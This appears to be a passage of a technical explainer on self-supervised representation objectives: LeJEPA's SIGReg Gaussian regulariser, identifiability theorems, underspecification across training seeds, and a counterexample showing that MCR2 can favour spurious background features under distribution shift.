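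Checking directly whether embeddings with hundreds of dimensions follow an isotropic Gaussian is difficult, so SIGReg checks their one-dimensional projections. It picks a random direction and projects every embedding onto it, which gives a list of numbers. If the embeddings follow an isotropic Gaussian, these numbers follow the standard bell curve whatever the direction. The converse is also true by the Cramér–Wold theorem. If the projections follow that curve in every direction, the embeddings must follow an isotropic Gaussian.

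For each direction, SIGReg applies the Epps–Pulley test to the projected numbers u₁ to u_B:

$$T=B\int\Big|\frac1B\sum_{n=1}^{B}e^{itu_n}-e^{-t^2/2}\Big|^2w(t)\,dt$$

The sum inside is the characteristic function of the list, which for numbers symmetric around zero is the average of cos(tu). The second term is the characteristic function of a perfect bell curve, and w(t) gives most weight to small t. SIGReg averages T over all the directions it draws.

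Recall the four photographs at (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1), which satisfied a penalty on variance and covariance perfectly. Projected onto the first axis, they give two values of 1 and two of −1:

| t | Four corners | All vectors at (0, 0) | Bell curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.54 | 1 | 0.61 |
| 2 | −0.42 | 1 | 0.14 |
| 3 | −0.99 | 1 | 0.01 |

SIGReg therefore penalizes an arrangement that the simpler penalty does not. It also penalizes complete collapse, because identical vectors at the origin have a characteristic function of 1 everywhere.

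Some non-Gaussian arrangements of embeddings can be detected only from certain directions. Balestriero and LeCun construct an X-shaped cloud of points whose two coordinates are uncorrelated and each exactly Gaussian. When the cloud is projected along one arm of the X, half of the points land on exactly zero. They placed this shape in two of 1,024 coordinates and moved 100 points by gradient descent to lower the penalty, which was computed along ten new random directions at each step. The X spread out towards a round cloud.

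In experiments with SIGReg, checking 16 new directions at each step easily outperformed checking a fixed set of thousands. But any finite set leaves other directions unchecked, and the bound on the remaining error shrinks quickly only if the distribution is smooth. Later work has found collapsed embeddings that SIGReg fails to detect.

### Why choose an isotropic Gaussian?

Because a developer trains the embedding before choosing a task, Balestriero and LeCun look for a distribution that works well for unknown tasks. They begin with linear probes.

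Suppose an embedding has two coordinates, with variances of 1.8 and 0.2, and a later label depends only on the second. Linear probes are usually trained with a penalty on large weights, which pulls the weights towards zero. With a penalty of 0.1 on the same scale as the variances, the probe underestimates the weight it needs by 0.1/(0.2 + 0.1), or 33%. This bias would be only 9% if both coordinates had a variance of 1. However, if the label depended on the first coordinate, the uneven embedding would do better, with a bias of 5%. Balestriero and LeCun prove that for any uneven embedding, some task exists on which it has more bias than an even one with the same total variance. Equal variances therefore reduce the worst-case bias when the later task is unknown.

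Without the penalty, the probe's weights also vary more from one training sample to another when the embedding's variances are unequal. The total variance of the weights is proportional to the sum of one over each embedding variance, which is 5.6 for the uneven embedding and 2 for the even one. This matters less for the probe's predictions, because ordinary least squares makes the same predictions if we stretch its inputs and refit the weights.

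Neither argument requires a bell curve, only equal variances. The Gaussian shape comes from an analysis of probes that average the labels of nearby training points. If more neighbours lie to the left of a new point than to its right, the average leans left. The size of this lean depends on how steeply the density of points changes, and the average squared steepness of its logarithm is called the Fisher information:

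$$J(p)=\mathbb{E}\,\|\nabla\log p(z)\|^2$$

Among distributions with the same total variance, the isotropic Gaussian has the lowest J. In the two-coordinate example, J is 2 for the even Gaussian and 5.6 for the uneven one.

The result for probes that average labels within a fixed radius assumes that labels are equally likely to change in every direction of the embedding. For a second type of probe, which gives closer points more weight, Balestriero and LeCun minimize a bound on the worst case over all sufficiently smooth labels. They summarize their overall argument as minimizing worst-case risk. A developer who already knows which tasks matter might prefer a different distribution of embeddings. The integrated errors in both results are averages over new points from the training distribution, so the theorems don't address distribution shift.

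Jenkinson Alvarez (2026), in *Beyond Isotropy in JEPAs*, objects that treating all directions alike is an assumption. If designers know which directions later tasks will emphasize, another covariance gives a lower worst-case variance of the task outputs, although this variance isn't prediction error. Equal variances can make it up to d times higher in an embedding with d dimensions. But when the important directions are unknown, every other fixed covariance can be just as bad, so the argument removes the isotropic target's special status without identifying a better target.

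Jenkinson Alvarez therefore drops the Gaussian target and uses equations from mechanics to structure the step that predicts one view from another. After 45 passes through ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet, the model's linear-probe accuracy was 7.5 percentage points higher than with SIGReg. On CIFAR-100, versions without the key mechanical properties kept their advantage, so the source of the gain is unclear.

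### Recovering the variables behind the data

The half of the LeJEPA loss that pulls related views together has to determine which photograph gets which vector. SIGReg doesn't determine this, and neither does the simpler penalty on variance and covariance.

*When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?* (Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero, 2026) analyses what the two halves achieve together. It assumes that an unknown function g produces each image x = g(z) from N hidden variables z, such as an object's position, colour and lighting. Each image is paired with another, such as a later frame, that g produces from slightly different values z′. The network sees only the images, so its embedding is some function h(z) of the hidden variables, and ideally the network would undo g.

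The case for Gaussian embeddings depends on three assumptions about the world. The variables are independent of one another, in both their values and their changes. They are stationary, which means that their new values, z′, have the same distribution as their old values, z. Each variable also changes with additive noise, so its new value is a function of its old value, plus a random amount that doesn't depend on the old value.

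For their main result, they add that every variable follows a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1, and changes according to

$$z'=\rho z+\sqrt{1-\rho^2}\,\eta$$

where η is fresh Gaussian noise and ρ, between 0 and 1, is the correlation between the two views. If ρ is 0.9, a variable at 2 has an expected next value of 1.8.

Theorem 1 concerns embeddings with N outputs that have an isotropic Gaussian distribution. For all of them,

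$$\mathbb{E}\,\|h(z')-h(z)\|^2\;\ge\;2(1-\rho)N$$

and the two sides are equal only if h(z) = Qz, where Q is a rotation or reflection. Any embedding that reaches the minimum is therefore a rotated or mirrored copy of the true variables. This property is called linear identifiability. It holds for arbitrary functions h, so it covers any network architecture that can represent the solution.

The proof uses Hermite polynomials, which split any feature of a Gaussian variable into a linear part, a quadratic part, a cubic part and so on. Different parts are uncorrelated, even across the two views. Between the views, the linear part has a correlation of ρ, the quadratic part ρ² and the cubic part ρ³. For example, the quadratic polynomial, z² − 1, equals 3 when z is 2. If ρ is 0.9, its expected value in the other view is 2.43, which is 81% of 3.

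If fractions w₁, w₂, w₃ and so on of a feature's variance lie in the successive parts, the feature's correlation between views is

$$w_1\rho+w_2\rho^2+w_3\rho^3+\dots\;\le\;\rho$$

With ρ = 0.9, a feature that is 80% linear and 20% quadratic has a correlation of 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.81 = 0.882 between two views of the same thing, while a purely linear feature reaches 0.9. Any curvature lowers this correlation, so the alignment loss pushes the network towards linear features.

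This argument needs a Gaussian distribution in the world, but not in the embedding. Klindt and colleagues point out that Theorem 1 uses only the embedding's whitened covariance, meaning that every coordinate has variance 1 and no two are correlated. The simple penalty that accepted the four corners would be enough, and SIGReg is one of several ways to meet this condition.

### When the variables aren't Gaussian

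Conversely, Theorem 2 shows that in worlds satisfying the three assumptions, the hidden variables must be Gaussian if the best whitened embeddings are always linear. Alignment favours the feature that changes most slowly from view to view. That feature can be a linear function of a hidden variable only if the slope of the variable's log density is also linear, which is true only of a Gaussian.

In other cases, the slowest feature of a variable only increases or only decreases with it, but along a curve. Suppose a ball drifts at random between two walls and bounces off them. The slowest feature follows a sine curve, so a ball halfway from the centre to a wall would appear 71% of the way there. The feature still determines the ball's position, but a linear probe can't recover it exactly.

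Besides being Gaussian, the variables must change at similar speeds. Imagine a video in which the light level has a correlation of 0.99 between frames and a sheep's position has a correlation of 0.95. The squared deviation of the light level from its average has a correlation of 0.99², or about 0.98, so a network with two outputs does better by using both for the light level than by using one for the sheep's position. Klindt and colleagues observed this kind of substitution in experiments. Avoiding it requires the fastest variable to change less than twice as fast as the slowest. Backgrounds often change more slowly than the things in front of them, so this condition could easily fail when spurious features are a concern.

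Klindt and colleagues argue for treating real variables as Gaussian because a Gaussian distribution requires the fewest assumptions for a given mean and variance, and because quantities made up of many small influences tend towards that distribution. They concede that observations alone can't settle whether real variables are Gaussian.

### When training stops short of the optimum

Real training never reaches the exact minimum, so Theorem 3 bounds the damage. Let δ be the amount by which the alignment loss exceeds the lowest value possible for the embedding's total variance, and let ε measure how far the embedding's covariance is from the whitened ideal. Then, for some rotation or reflection Q,

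$$\mathbb{E}\,\|h(z)-Qz\|^2\le D+(\varepsilon+D)^2,\qquad D=\frac{\delta}{2\rho(1-\rho)}$$

Suppose ρ is 0.9, δ is 0.018 and ε is 0.05. Then D is 0.018/0.18 = 0.1, and the squared error, summed over all the variables, is at most 0.1 + 0.15² = 0.1225. This is small, since each variable has a variance of 1. The same slack allows much more error when the views are almost identical. At ρ = 0.99, D rises to 0.91 and the bound to 1.83.

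The bound does not specify how many images or training steps are needed to make δ and ε small. Calculating δ also requires knowing ρ, which is a setting in a simulation but is unknown for a collection of photographs. The bound therefore explains why near-success should be good enough, but developers of ordinary image models cannot use it to calculate a guarantee for their models.

Klindt and colleagues checked the proofs of all their theorems in Lean, a computer proof checker, taking some standard results as given.

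### Simulations and a robot arm

Klindt and colleagues first scrambled two Gaussian variables with four different functions and trained small networks with the LeJEPA loss. One of these functions twists the plane into a spiral, which mixes the variables thoroughly but leaves their joint distribution exactly Gaussian. The raw data would already pass SIGReg's test, so the network could recover the variables only by aligning views. The network did recover them, up to rotation.

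How well the network recovered the variables depended on the balance between the two parts of the loss. In 189 runs, the best settings gave an R² (the share of variance that a linear fit explains) above 0.97. When λ was 0.5, R² fell to about zero because the embeddings were Gaussian but contained no information about the variables, so a good SIGReg value alone is not evidence of recovery.

A larger test used from 2 to 4,096 variables. R² stayed above 0.999 up to 2,048 variables. At 4,096, it dropped to 0.66 with 256 examples per training step but was 0.999 with 1,024. The encoder had the same kind of layers as the scrambling function, run in reverse, so it was guaranteed to be able to represent a solution. Ordinary networks don't have this guarantee, although a standard one did recover eight variables with an R² of 0.99.

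The robot experiment used Reacher, a simulated arm whose two joint angles were the hidden variables. The network received images of 64 × 64 pixels. When the angles followed the Gaussian process in the theorem, R² was 0.67 at a view correlation of 0.3 and rose to 0.95 at correlations of 0.9 or more.

In the next experiment, the angles came from recordings of a trained controller moving the same arm. This time, the true angles never explained more than 50% of the variance in the embedding. At the best gap between frames, a linear fit still recovered each angle from the embedding with an R² of about 0.8. With neighbouring frames, it couldn't recover the wrist angle at all.

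This result agrees with Theorem 2 but doesn't isolate the cause. The wrist spent much of its time near two positions, the joints moved at different speeds and the shoulder sometimes turned past a full half-circle, so several assumptions failed at once. The test images also showed Gaussian poses in every condition, so the networks trained on recordings faced a distribution shift that the others did not, which could explain part of the gap. Still, the same arm and the same loss gave very different representations when only the training poses changed, so someone who knew the objective but not the data could not have predicted the result.

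Klindt and colleagues also prove that planning in a rotated copy of the variables gives the same actions as planning in the true ones, as long as rotation doesn't change the quantity being minimized. Distance to a goal meets this condition if the goal is rotated too. To test this, they drew straight lines between the embeddings of 30 pairs of start and goal images and traced the arm positions along the way. With the best network trained on Gaussian poses, the paths were statistically indistinguishable in length from direct movements of the joints, while paths from the network trained on recordings were longer.

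### What recovery up to rotation means under shift

Suppose a network has recovered two variables from an animal photograph, the animal's woolliness a and the background's greenness b, but has rotated them by 45°. Its two outputs are (a + b)/√2 and (a − b)/√2. For a woolly sheep on grass, with a = 1 and b = 1, the outputs are (1.41, 0). For the same sheep on rock, with b = −1, they are (0, 1.41). These two vectors are far apart, but adding the two outputs and dividing by √2 gives a woolliness of 1 in both cases.

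If recovery is exact, this reading stays correct no matter how often woolly animals appear on rock, because the encoder's map from variables to vectors doesn't depend on how common each combination is in later data. This makes the reading more robust to one kind of distribution shift.

The objective also makes training runs more consistent, because two runs that both reach the optimum can differ only by a rotation or reflection. A linear probe with the usual penalty on squared weights makes identical predictions from a representation and its rotated or reflected copy, so both runs would give the same answer for every new photograph. The 100 copies of BERT that disagreed so widely had no comparable guarantee.

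But the embedding represents the background as accurately as the animal, and the labels determine which of them the probe uses. If woolliness and greenness are always equal in the labelled photographs, a probe trained to predict woolliness gives each a weight of one half, and its output for the sheep on rock is zero. Every training run would produce the same error, so the error is predictable even though the probe isn't robust.

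The guarantee also has limits before any probe is involved:

- If woolliness and greenness go together in the images used to train the encoder, the variables aren't independent and Theorem 1 doesn't apply.
- A new camera or hospital scanner changes g, the function that turns variables into images. The encoder learned to undo the old one.
- An encoder with fewer outputs than there are variables keeps only part of the information. With four outputs and eight variables, it recovered about half, and Klindt and colleagues say that which part survives is an open question.
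- The error bound in Theorem 3 is an average over the training distribution. If all of the 0.12 fell on the rarest 2% of inputs, the squared error there would be about 6, and a shift could make those inputs common.

### Recovering individual variables

A linear probe can undo a rotation of the embedding, but the rotation can still cause problems for other uses. *DSReg* (Zheng, Klindt and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a household robot that must slide a cup to the left without moving a nearby knife. If one coordinate of the robot's representation mixes the positions of the two objects, a change meant for the cup also affects the knife. No test of the embedding's distribution can reveal this mixing, because rotating an isotropic Gaussian does not change its distribution.

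Zheng and colleagues look instead at which pixels each variable affects. The cup's position changes some pixels and the knife's position changes others, whereas a mixture of the two changes both sets. Their method takes a representation that is already correct up to rotation and searches for the rotation that minimizes the number of pixels each coordinate affects, summed over all coordinates. They prove that this recovers every variable, except for its sign and the order of the variables, if no two variables affect exactly the same set of pixels and their effects don't cancel. The sets may overlap, and one may contain another, as when lighting affects the whole picture. In an experiment where two variables affected the same set, the method recovered the pair as a whole but couldn't separate them.

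On networks trained from rendered images, the method matched a rotation fitted using the true values. Zheng and colleagues have not yet tried it on a physical robot. The method starts from a representation that is correct up to rotation, so it also relies on the assumptions behind that result.

Conditioning on actions is one way to avoid the Gaussian assumption. *I Act Therefore I Am* (Liu, Huang and Shi, 2026) studies a JEPA that also receives the action taken between two observations. If different actions change the behaviour of the variables in sufficiently different ways, the mixtures can be told apart. This requires 2d + 1 suitable actions for d variables, so an arm with two joints needs five. Training maximizes the likelihood of the next embedding together with the entropy of the embeddings, without a Gaussian target for their overall distribution.

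At the optimum, each coordinate corresponds to one variable, but the relationship may be nonlinear, so a linear probe may not recover the variable exactly. In tests on images, Liu and colleagues report better recovery of the variables and better transfer to settings where the variables change according to rules absent from training. In their result, recovery depends on the variety of actions in the data, just as it depended on the variety of poses in the Reacher experiment.

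## The case that a good objective value does not fix behaviour under shift

If two networks can score equally well on an objective and still behave differently in a new hospital or on a new background, a good score is not enough to predict how either will behave there. Sceptics first made this argument about ordinary losses. Since 2026 they have also had an exact counterexample for MCR2, the coding-rate objective that spreads out the data as a whole and compresses each class.

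### Equal scores, different behaviour

A training procedure is underspecified if it could return many models that do equally well on held-out data from the training distribution. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with a standard epidemic model, in which β is the number of people each infected person would infect per day if everyone else were still susceptible, and D is the number of days a person stays infectious. Early case numbers grow at a rate of β − 1/D, so they determine this difference but not β or D separately. A β of 0.3 with 10 infectious days and a β of 0.7 with 2 days both give growth of 0.2 a day, but the first epidemic peaks with 30% of the population infected and the second with 4.5%.

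When D'Amour and colleagues fitted this model to simulated early case numbers, the predicted peak depended on the arbitrary starting value they gave D. The simulated epidemic followed the model exactly, so this dependence did not come from an error in the theory of how the disease spreads.

Neural networks have far more adjustable numbers than this. The same researchers trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, that differed only in their seed. On ordinary ImageNet photographs, the copies averaged 75.9% accuracy, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions, they averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. A copy's accuracy on ordinary images did not reliably predict its accuracy on corrupted ones. A much larger network, first trained on 300 million images, was more robust, but its copies also varied more under shift, with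 a standard deviation of 1.9 points on low-contrast images and 0.1 on ordinary ones.

The language evidence comes from smaller models. D'Amour and colleagues trained BERT from scratch five times and fine-tuned each version 20 times to judge how similar two sentences are. The 100 models' scores correlated with human judgements at 0.87 to 0.90. But the correlation between the models' gender associations for professions and US employment figures varied widely, from 0.3 to 0.7.

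Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy (2026), in *Fairness Beyond a Single Run*, fine-tuned a speech recognition system with a 2-billion-weight language model on audiobook recordings six times, using different random seeds. On new audiobook recordings, the word error rates of the six runs differed by at most 0.04 percentage points. On Common Voice, a separate collection of recordings, they differed by up to 8.57 points, and the run with the lowest error on audiobooks had the highest error. All six runs started from identical weights, so the seed could affect little more than the order of the examples and which connections training randomly switched off.

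Better data can reduce this variation. When the training data went from 460 hours of speech to 960 hours of more varied speech, the seed had less effect on the differences in error between demographic groups, but it still had some. Agreement between runs also depends on the input. Fehlauer and colleagues' language models agreed less on rare words and content words than on common words and function words.

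D'Amour and colleagues distinguish underspecification from a more familiar cause of failure, in which the training data make the wrong feature the best one to use. For example, in some photographs of skin lesions, doctors had drawn ink around the lesions they judged cancerous. If the ink reflects information that is missing from the rest of the photograph, a classifier needs it to get the best possible score. Every well-trained copy would then fail in the same way once the ink was gone, so people could predict the failure. With underspecification, a sound solution scores as well as the unsound ones, and different copies can fail in different ways.

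A representation objective could still be useful. D'Amour and colleagues call for methods that push training towards solutions suited to each application, and their results suggest that this need not reduce accuracy when there is no shift. But the objective has to constrain the property on which the competing solutions differ.

### What a stated property leaves open

Researchers tried an earlier version of this idea with disentanglement, in which each coordinate of a representation corresponds to one factor behind the data, such as an object's colour or position. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) proved in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* that no method can guarantee disentanglement from unlabelled images alone.

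Their proof concerns factors that are independent of one another. We can always mix such factors into new variables that have exactly the same distribution, even though every new variable depends on every old one. For continuous factors, one way is to transform each factor so that it follows a bell curve, rotate the factors together and then reverse the transformation. A world built from the original factors and a world built from the mixtures would produce the same images equally often. A representation that is disentangled in one world is entangled in the other, and we couldn't tell which world we are in even from an infinite number of images.

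This is compatible with the identifiability theorem for Gaussian embeddings, because that theorem uses pairs of related views, assumes a particular distribution for the factors, and guarantees recovery only up to a rotation. According to *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020), real images may have structure that the impossibility theorem ignores, and training may naturally favour the disentangled solution. Disentanglement is therefore still possible in practice, but predicting it from the objective also requires assumptions about the data and the method.

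Locatello and colleagues also trained more than 12,000 models with six disentanglement methods on seven datasets of simple images. All six were types of variational autoencoder, a network that encodes each image as a small cloud of possible vectors and rebuilds the image from a vector drawn from that cloud. The methods' penalties largely succeeded in making the coordinates of these drawn vectors uncorrelated. But researchers normally use the centre of the cloud as the representation, and with one exception, stronger penalties generally made the coordinates of the centres more correlated.

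On average, the choice of objective explained only 37% of the variance in disentanglement scores. The objective and the strength of its penalty together explained 59%, and the seed explained the rest. Reconstruction error and other quantities that need no labels did not reliably identify the well-disentangled models, so a developer could not use the training objective to pick a good run. Later classifiers also did not reliably need fewer labelled examples when disentanglement scores were higher. These percentages come from older methods and toy-like images, and may not apply to LeJEPA or MCR2. But they show that a method can satisfy its penalty while the property its designers wanted still depends largely on chance.

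### A readable rule can produce an unreadable network

Supporters of CRATE and ReduNet could answer that these methods specify the layers as well as the target. But an online essay, *Glass box learners want to be black box*, argues that a clear learning procedure need not produce a clear result. It gives the example of transformers, where the training algorithm is fairly simple but the resulting language model is highly complicated. The essay also cites Shane Legg's proof that a program that can learn to predict all sequences up to some level of complexity must itself be about that complex. If the world is complicated, a capable model of it will be too, even if the program that trained it is short.

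A commenter illustrates this with the fact that tyres are usually black. Writing such facts into the source code would make it enormous and hard to follow. If the system learns them instead, they are stored in its weights, and readable source code doesn't make those weights readable.

The essay is, by its own description, intuitive speculation, and it targets the hope for an elegant program for general intelligence, not representation objectives. These objectives do specify part of the learned result. At an MCR2 optimum we know that the classes lie in perpendicular subspaces, which is more than anyone knows in advance about a network trained only on its outputs. Another commenter argues that a well-understood design can rule out particular failures even if it can't rule out all of them. So it matters which failures perpendicular subspaces rule out.

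### Two features that can both satisfy MCR2

*On the Limits of Maximal Coding Rate Reduction for Out-of-Distribution Generalisation* (Zhou, Bi and colleagues, 2026) studies this with a model small enough to solve exactly. The model can be illustrated with a set of photographs, half of sheep and half of goats. Each photograph has two features, the animal's shape and the background. The shape always matches the label. The background is usually grass for sheep and rock for goats, but is swapped with probability δ. If δ is 0.01, one sheep in a hundred stands on rock and one goat in a hundred stands on grass.

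An encoder turns each photograph into a vector of two numbers with length 1. We can compare two encoders:

- The shape encoder places sheep at (1, 0) and goats at (0, 1).
- The background encoder places grass at (1, 0) and rock at (0, 1).

For both, the best classifier on the training data assigns the label "sheep" to (1, 0) and "goat" to (0, 1).

The highest possible value of the MCR2 objective in this model, in nats, is

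$$J^*=\ln\!\Big(1+\frac a2\Big)-\tfrac12\ln(1+a),\qquad a=\frac{2}{\varepsilon^2}$$

where ε is the permitted coding error. An encoder reaches this value only if each class lies on a single line through the origin and the two lines are perpendicular. The shape encoder always does. When ε² is 0.5, a is 4 and the optimum is ln 3 − ½ ln 5 = 0.294 nats. This equals the 0.42 bits that the perpendicular lines of sheep and lorries achieved in the earlier example.

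The background encoder comes close. When δ is 0.01, 99% of sheep are at (1, 0) and 1% are at (0, 1). The determinant for the sheep is then (1 + 4 × 0.99)(1 + 4 × 0.01) = 5.158, compared with 5 for the shape encoder, and the goats give the same figure. Half of all photographs are still at each point, so the determinant for the whole set remains 9. The objective is ½ ln 9 − ½ ln 5.158 = 0.278 nats, or 0.016 below the optimum. In general, the background encoder falls short by

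$$\Gamma=\tfrac12\ln\!\Big(1+\frac{a^2}{1+a}\,\delta(1-\delta)\Big)$$

and its classifier is wrong exactly as often as the background is, with an error rate of δ.

Now suppose the correlation reverses, so that 99% of sheep stand on rock and 99% of goats on grass. The classifier's error rises from 1% to 99%. But the formula contains δ only in the product δ(1 − δ), which is the same for 0.01 and 0.99, so the coding value stays at 0.278. The shape encoder still makes no errors. With a = 4, the results for other values of δ are:

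| How often the background misleads in training | Coding value of the background encoder (nats) | Shortfall from the optimum | Error after reversal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 0.294 | 0 | 100% |
| 0.1% | 0.292 | 0.002 | 99.9% |
| 1% | 0.278 | 0.016 | 99% |
| 5% | 0.223 | 0.071 | 95% |

The reversal would also be hard to notice by monitoring the vectors without labels, because half of them lie at each point both before and after it. A classifier refitted on new labels would again be right 99% of the time, because the representation still separates the animals. The old classifier fails because the animals have swapped points.

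The main theorem extends this to any fixed coding precision and any finite number of training environments, such as different farms. For any tolerance, however small, there are training farms where the background encoder comes within that tolerance of the optimum, and a test farm where its classifier's error is within the same tolerance of 100%. With a = 4, the encoder falls short of the optimum by at most 1.6 times the largest proportion of misleading backgrounds on any training farm. Every combination of animal and background occurs on every farm, so the classifier fails even though training included every combination it is tested on.

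More data doesn't help either. In simulations with up to a million samples per environment, Zhou and colleagues' estimates of the coding value steadily improved, but the target error stayed at about 99.9%. Because they wrote both encoders by hand, the simulations confirm the algebra but provide no evidence about what training would find.

### Requiring the same optimum in every environment

If the background is a more reliable clue on some farms than on others, this difference could reveal that the clue is spurious. Invariant risk minimization (IRM) uses this idea by looking for a representation on which the same classifier is optimal in every training environment. A related method, risk extrapolation (REx), penalizes differences in loss between environments.

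Zhou and colleagues tried to transfer the idea to MCR2. They allow a matrix, which they call a coding operator, to change the directions of the vectors while keeping their length at 1. They then require one operator to maximize the coding objective in all the training environments at once. For the background encoder, the operator decides where to put the vector for grass and the vector for rock. The result depends only on the angle φ between the two:

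$$J=\tfrac12\ln\frac{1+a+\tfrac{a^2}{4}\sin^2\varphi}{1+a+a^2\delta(1-\delta)\sin^2\varphi}$$

With a = 4, on a farm where the background misleads 1% of the time, this value rises from 0 when the two vectors coincide to 0.160 at 45° and 0.278 at 90°. On a farm where it misleads 2% of the time, the values are 0, 0.153 and 0.263. The best angle is 90° on both farms, including after a reversal. The background encoder therefore satisfies the new requirement exactly, even though its classifier can still fail almost completely. The requirement keeps grass and rock well separated regardless of which animal stands on which.

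This failure comes from how Zhou and colleagues adapted IRM, not from IRM itself. Grass implies a sheep with 99% probability on the first farm and 98% on the second. A classifier that outputs probabilities can't be optimal for both, so IRM with the usual logistic loss would reject the background encoder. REx would also detect a difference, since the losses on the two farms are unequal. But if the background were misleading equally often on every training farm, neither method would detect the problem. Zhou and colleagues also cite earlier proofs that IRM can accept predictors based on the environment, and that practical versions of it can miss the intended invariance even in simple settings.

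### The Waterbirds test

Zhou and colleagues also trained a real network on Waterbirds, a dataset for telling landbirds from waterbirds. In the training images, 95% of waterbirds appear against a water background and 95% of landbirds against a land background.

They suspected that MCR2 would pick up the background because its objective rewards variation within a class, and both the birds and the background vary. If representing the background gives a higher coding value than representing the birds, maximizing the objective favours the background.

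They trained a ResNet-18, a smaller relative of ResNet-50, from scratch with MCR2 alone. They then fitted a linear probe to the representations of the same training images and tested it on birds over the unusual background:

| Test images | Number | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Landbirds over water | 2,255 | 57.07% |
| Waterbirds over land | 642 | 10.90% |
| Both groups | 2,897 | 46.84% |

The very poor result for waterbirds over land is consistent with reliance on the background. Maps of which pixels most affected the representation also showed more sensitivity to the scenery than to much of the bird, although Zhou and colleagues show only one such map per class. But reliance on the background can't be the whole explanation, because a classifier that used only the background would score 0% on both groups. The network might also have had trouble recognizing waterbirds in general, or have been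 too ready to answer "landbird". Always giving that answer would have scored 77.8% on the two groups combined. Accuracy on waterbirds over water would help to separate these explanations, but Zhou and colleagues don't report results for the usual backgrounds.

They also didn't train a comparison network with cross-entropy or any other loss, so the test can't show that MCR2 makes a network more dependent on backgrounds than ordinary training does. They used a single seed, so the test doesn't measure consistency between runs. But one network trained with MCR2 did badly under this shift, which is enough to refute the idea that the objective protects against spurious features by itself.

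### Would training choose the background encoder?

The strict theoretical counterexample concerns encoders close to the optimum. If the background is sometimes misleading in training, the shape encoder has a higher coding value than the background encoder. Zhou and colleagues prove that every encoder with exactly the highest value puts all sheep on one line and all goats on a perpendicular line, whatever their backgrounds. The best classifier for such an encoder makes no errors on any farm in the model. An encoder at the exact optimum can fail completely only if the background is never misleading in training, and then every photograph after the reversal is of a kind absent from the training data.

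This defence needs a sufficiently flexible classifier, because a sheep can lie at either end of the line for its class. Suppose an encoder puts sheep on grass at (1, 0), sheep on rock at (−1, 0), goats on rock at (0, 1) and goats on grass at (0, −1). Its coding value is exactly optimal, but no straight line separates the sheep from the goats. If the background is misleading 1% of the time in training, a linear probe fitted by logistic regression would fit the common combinations and misclassify both rare ones. Its error would rise from 1% to 99% after the reversal, just as with the background encoder. Researchers often judge representations with linear probes, so even an exactly optimal coding value might not protect them from this failure.

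When the background misleads 5% of the time, as in Waterbirds, the background encoder in the two-feature model loses 0.071 of 0.294 nats, about a quarter. Designers can increase this loss by demanding finer coding precision. If the background misleads 1% of the time, raising a from 4 to 100 increases the loss from 5% to 21% of the optimum. At any fixed precision, though, the loss approaches zero as the background becomes perfectly reliable.

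The shift in the theorem is also extreme. After the reversal, the misleading combinations are 99 times as common as before, and this factor grows without limit as the shortfall approaches zero. Users who know that their data will change less can expect much smaller errors. If no combination became more than five times as common, a classifier with a 1% error rate in training would have an error rate of at most 5% afterwards. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that their result doesn't exclude guarantees of this kind.

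Their analysis leaves open which encoder gradient descent would find. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues give a reason not to assume that the higher-scoring solution always wins. They draw on singular learning theory, a branch of statistics that applies to models such as neural networks, in which many settings of the weights can produce the same function. In Bayesian learning, the preferred solution after n examples is roughly the one with the lowest value of

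$$n\,\ell+\lambda\ln n$$

where ℓ is the average loss and λ measures complexity. The complexity is low when the weights can vary in many directions without raising the loss.

Suppose a simple solution has a loss 0.01 nats higher than a complex one, but a λ that is lower by 10. After 1,000 examples, the higher loss counts 10 against the simple solution and the lower λ counts 69 for it, so it is preferred. After 10,000 examples the figures are 100 and 92, so the complex solution is preferred. If a network can represent the background more simply than the shape, it might use the background for much of training, even though this scores lower on the objective. This is only an analogy for MCR2, because the theory concerns a loss averaged over separate examples and an idealized Bayesian learner. It is still a hypothesis that ordinary training follows the same preference.

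Experiments on small transformers support the broader claim that factors other than the objective value influence which rule a model learns. Li and colleagues used a parenthesis task in which a counting rule and a nesting rule both fit the training data perfectly. Networks with one layer never learned the nesting rule. Weight decay, a standard penalty on large weights, made two-layer networks more likely to learn nesting but three-layer networks more likely to learn counting. Someone who knew only the objective could not have predicted these effects.

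Wang and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning*, changed which rule networks learned by changing the training data. They measured how individual training strings affected the complexity of each rule, then used the results to design extra strings that both rules classify the same way. They trained 100 networks on each version of the data and tested them on strings where the rules disagree. On the original data, the networks' answers agreed with the nesting rule 31% of the time on average. Adding one kind of extra string reduced this to 0.4%, and adding another raised it to 49.7%.

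Both changes went in the direction Wang and Murfet had predicted. In the second case, however, they had expected the extra strings to make the counting rule more complex, but the strings made the nesting rule simpler instead. The networks also continued to differ in which rule they learned, so the method changed the probabilities without determining what any one network would learn. The result is still promising for predictability, and it came from studying the data while the training objective stayed the same.

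### A condition that limits the error

Zhou and colleagues also state a condition that does provide a guarantee. It uses the total variation distance between two distributions, which is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to any one event. For each class y, let ρ_y be an upper limit on this distance between the class's vectors in the old setting and its vectors in the new one. If the proportions p_y of the classes stay the same, then for any fixed classifier

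$$|\text{new error}-\text{old error}|\;\le\;\sum_y p_y\,\rho_y$$

If the vectors of sheep and of goats each shift by a distance of at most 0.03, a classifier with 1% error can have at most 4% error in the new setting. For the shape encoder, the distance is 0 however the backgrounds change, so its error can't change. For the background encoder, a reversal from 1% to 99% gives a distance of 0.98 in each class, and its error increases by the same amount.

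This condition, unlike a coding value, concerns where each class's vectors will be in the new setting, which makes it hard to check in advance. Measuring the distance directly requires labelled data from the new hospital or farm, and with that data a developer could measure the error itself. To use the bound as a forecast, the developer needs an independent reason to believe that each class's vectors will stay in place.

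Zhou and colleagues suggest that such a reason could come from paired examples in which someone has deliberately changed one feature, or from transformations known to preserve the label. For instance, developers could paste the same sheep onto grass and onto rock and train the network to give both pictures the same vector. The shape encoder would meet this requirement, but the background encoder would not. The choice of pairs matters because two crops of a single photograph, the usual views in LeJEPA, often contain the same grass, and a network can make their vectors agree by representing the grass.

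## The case that next-token and contrastive losses also specify a representation

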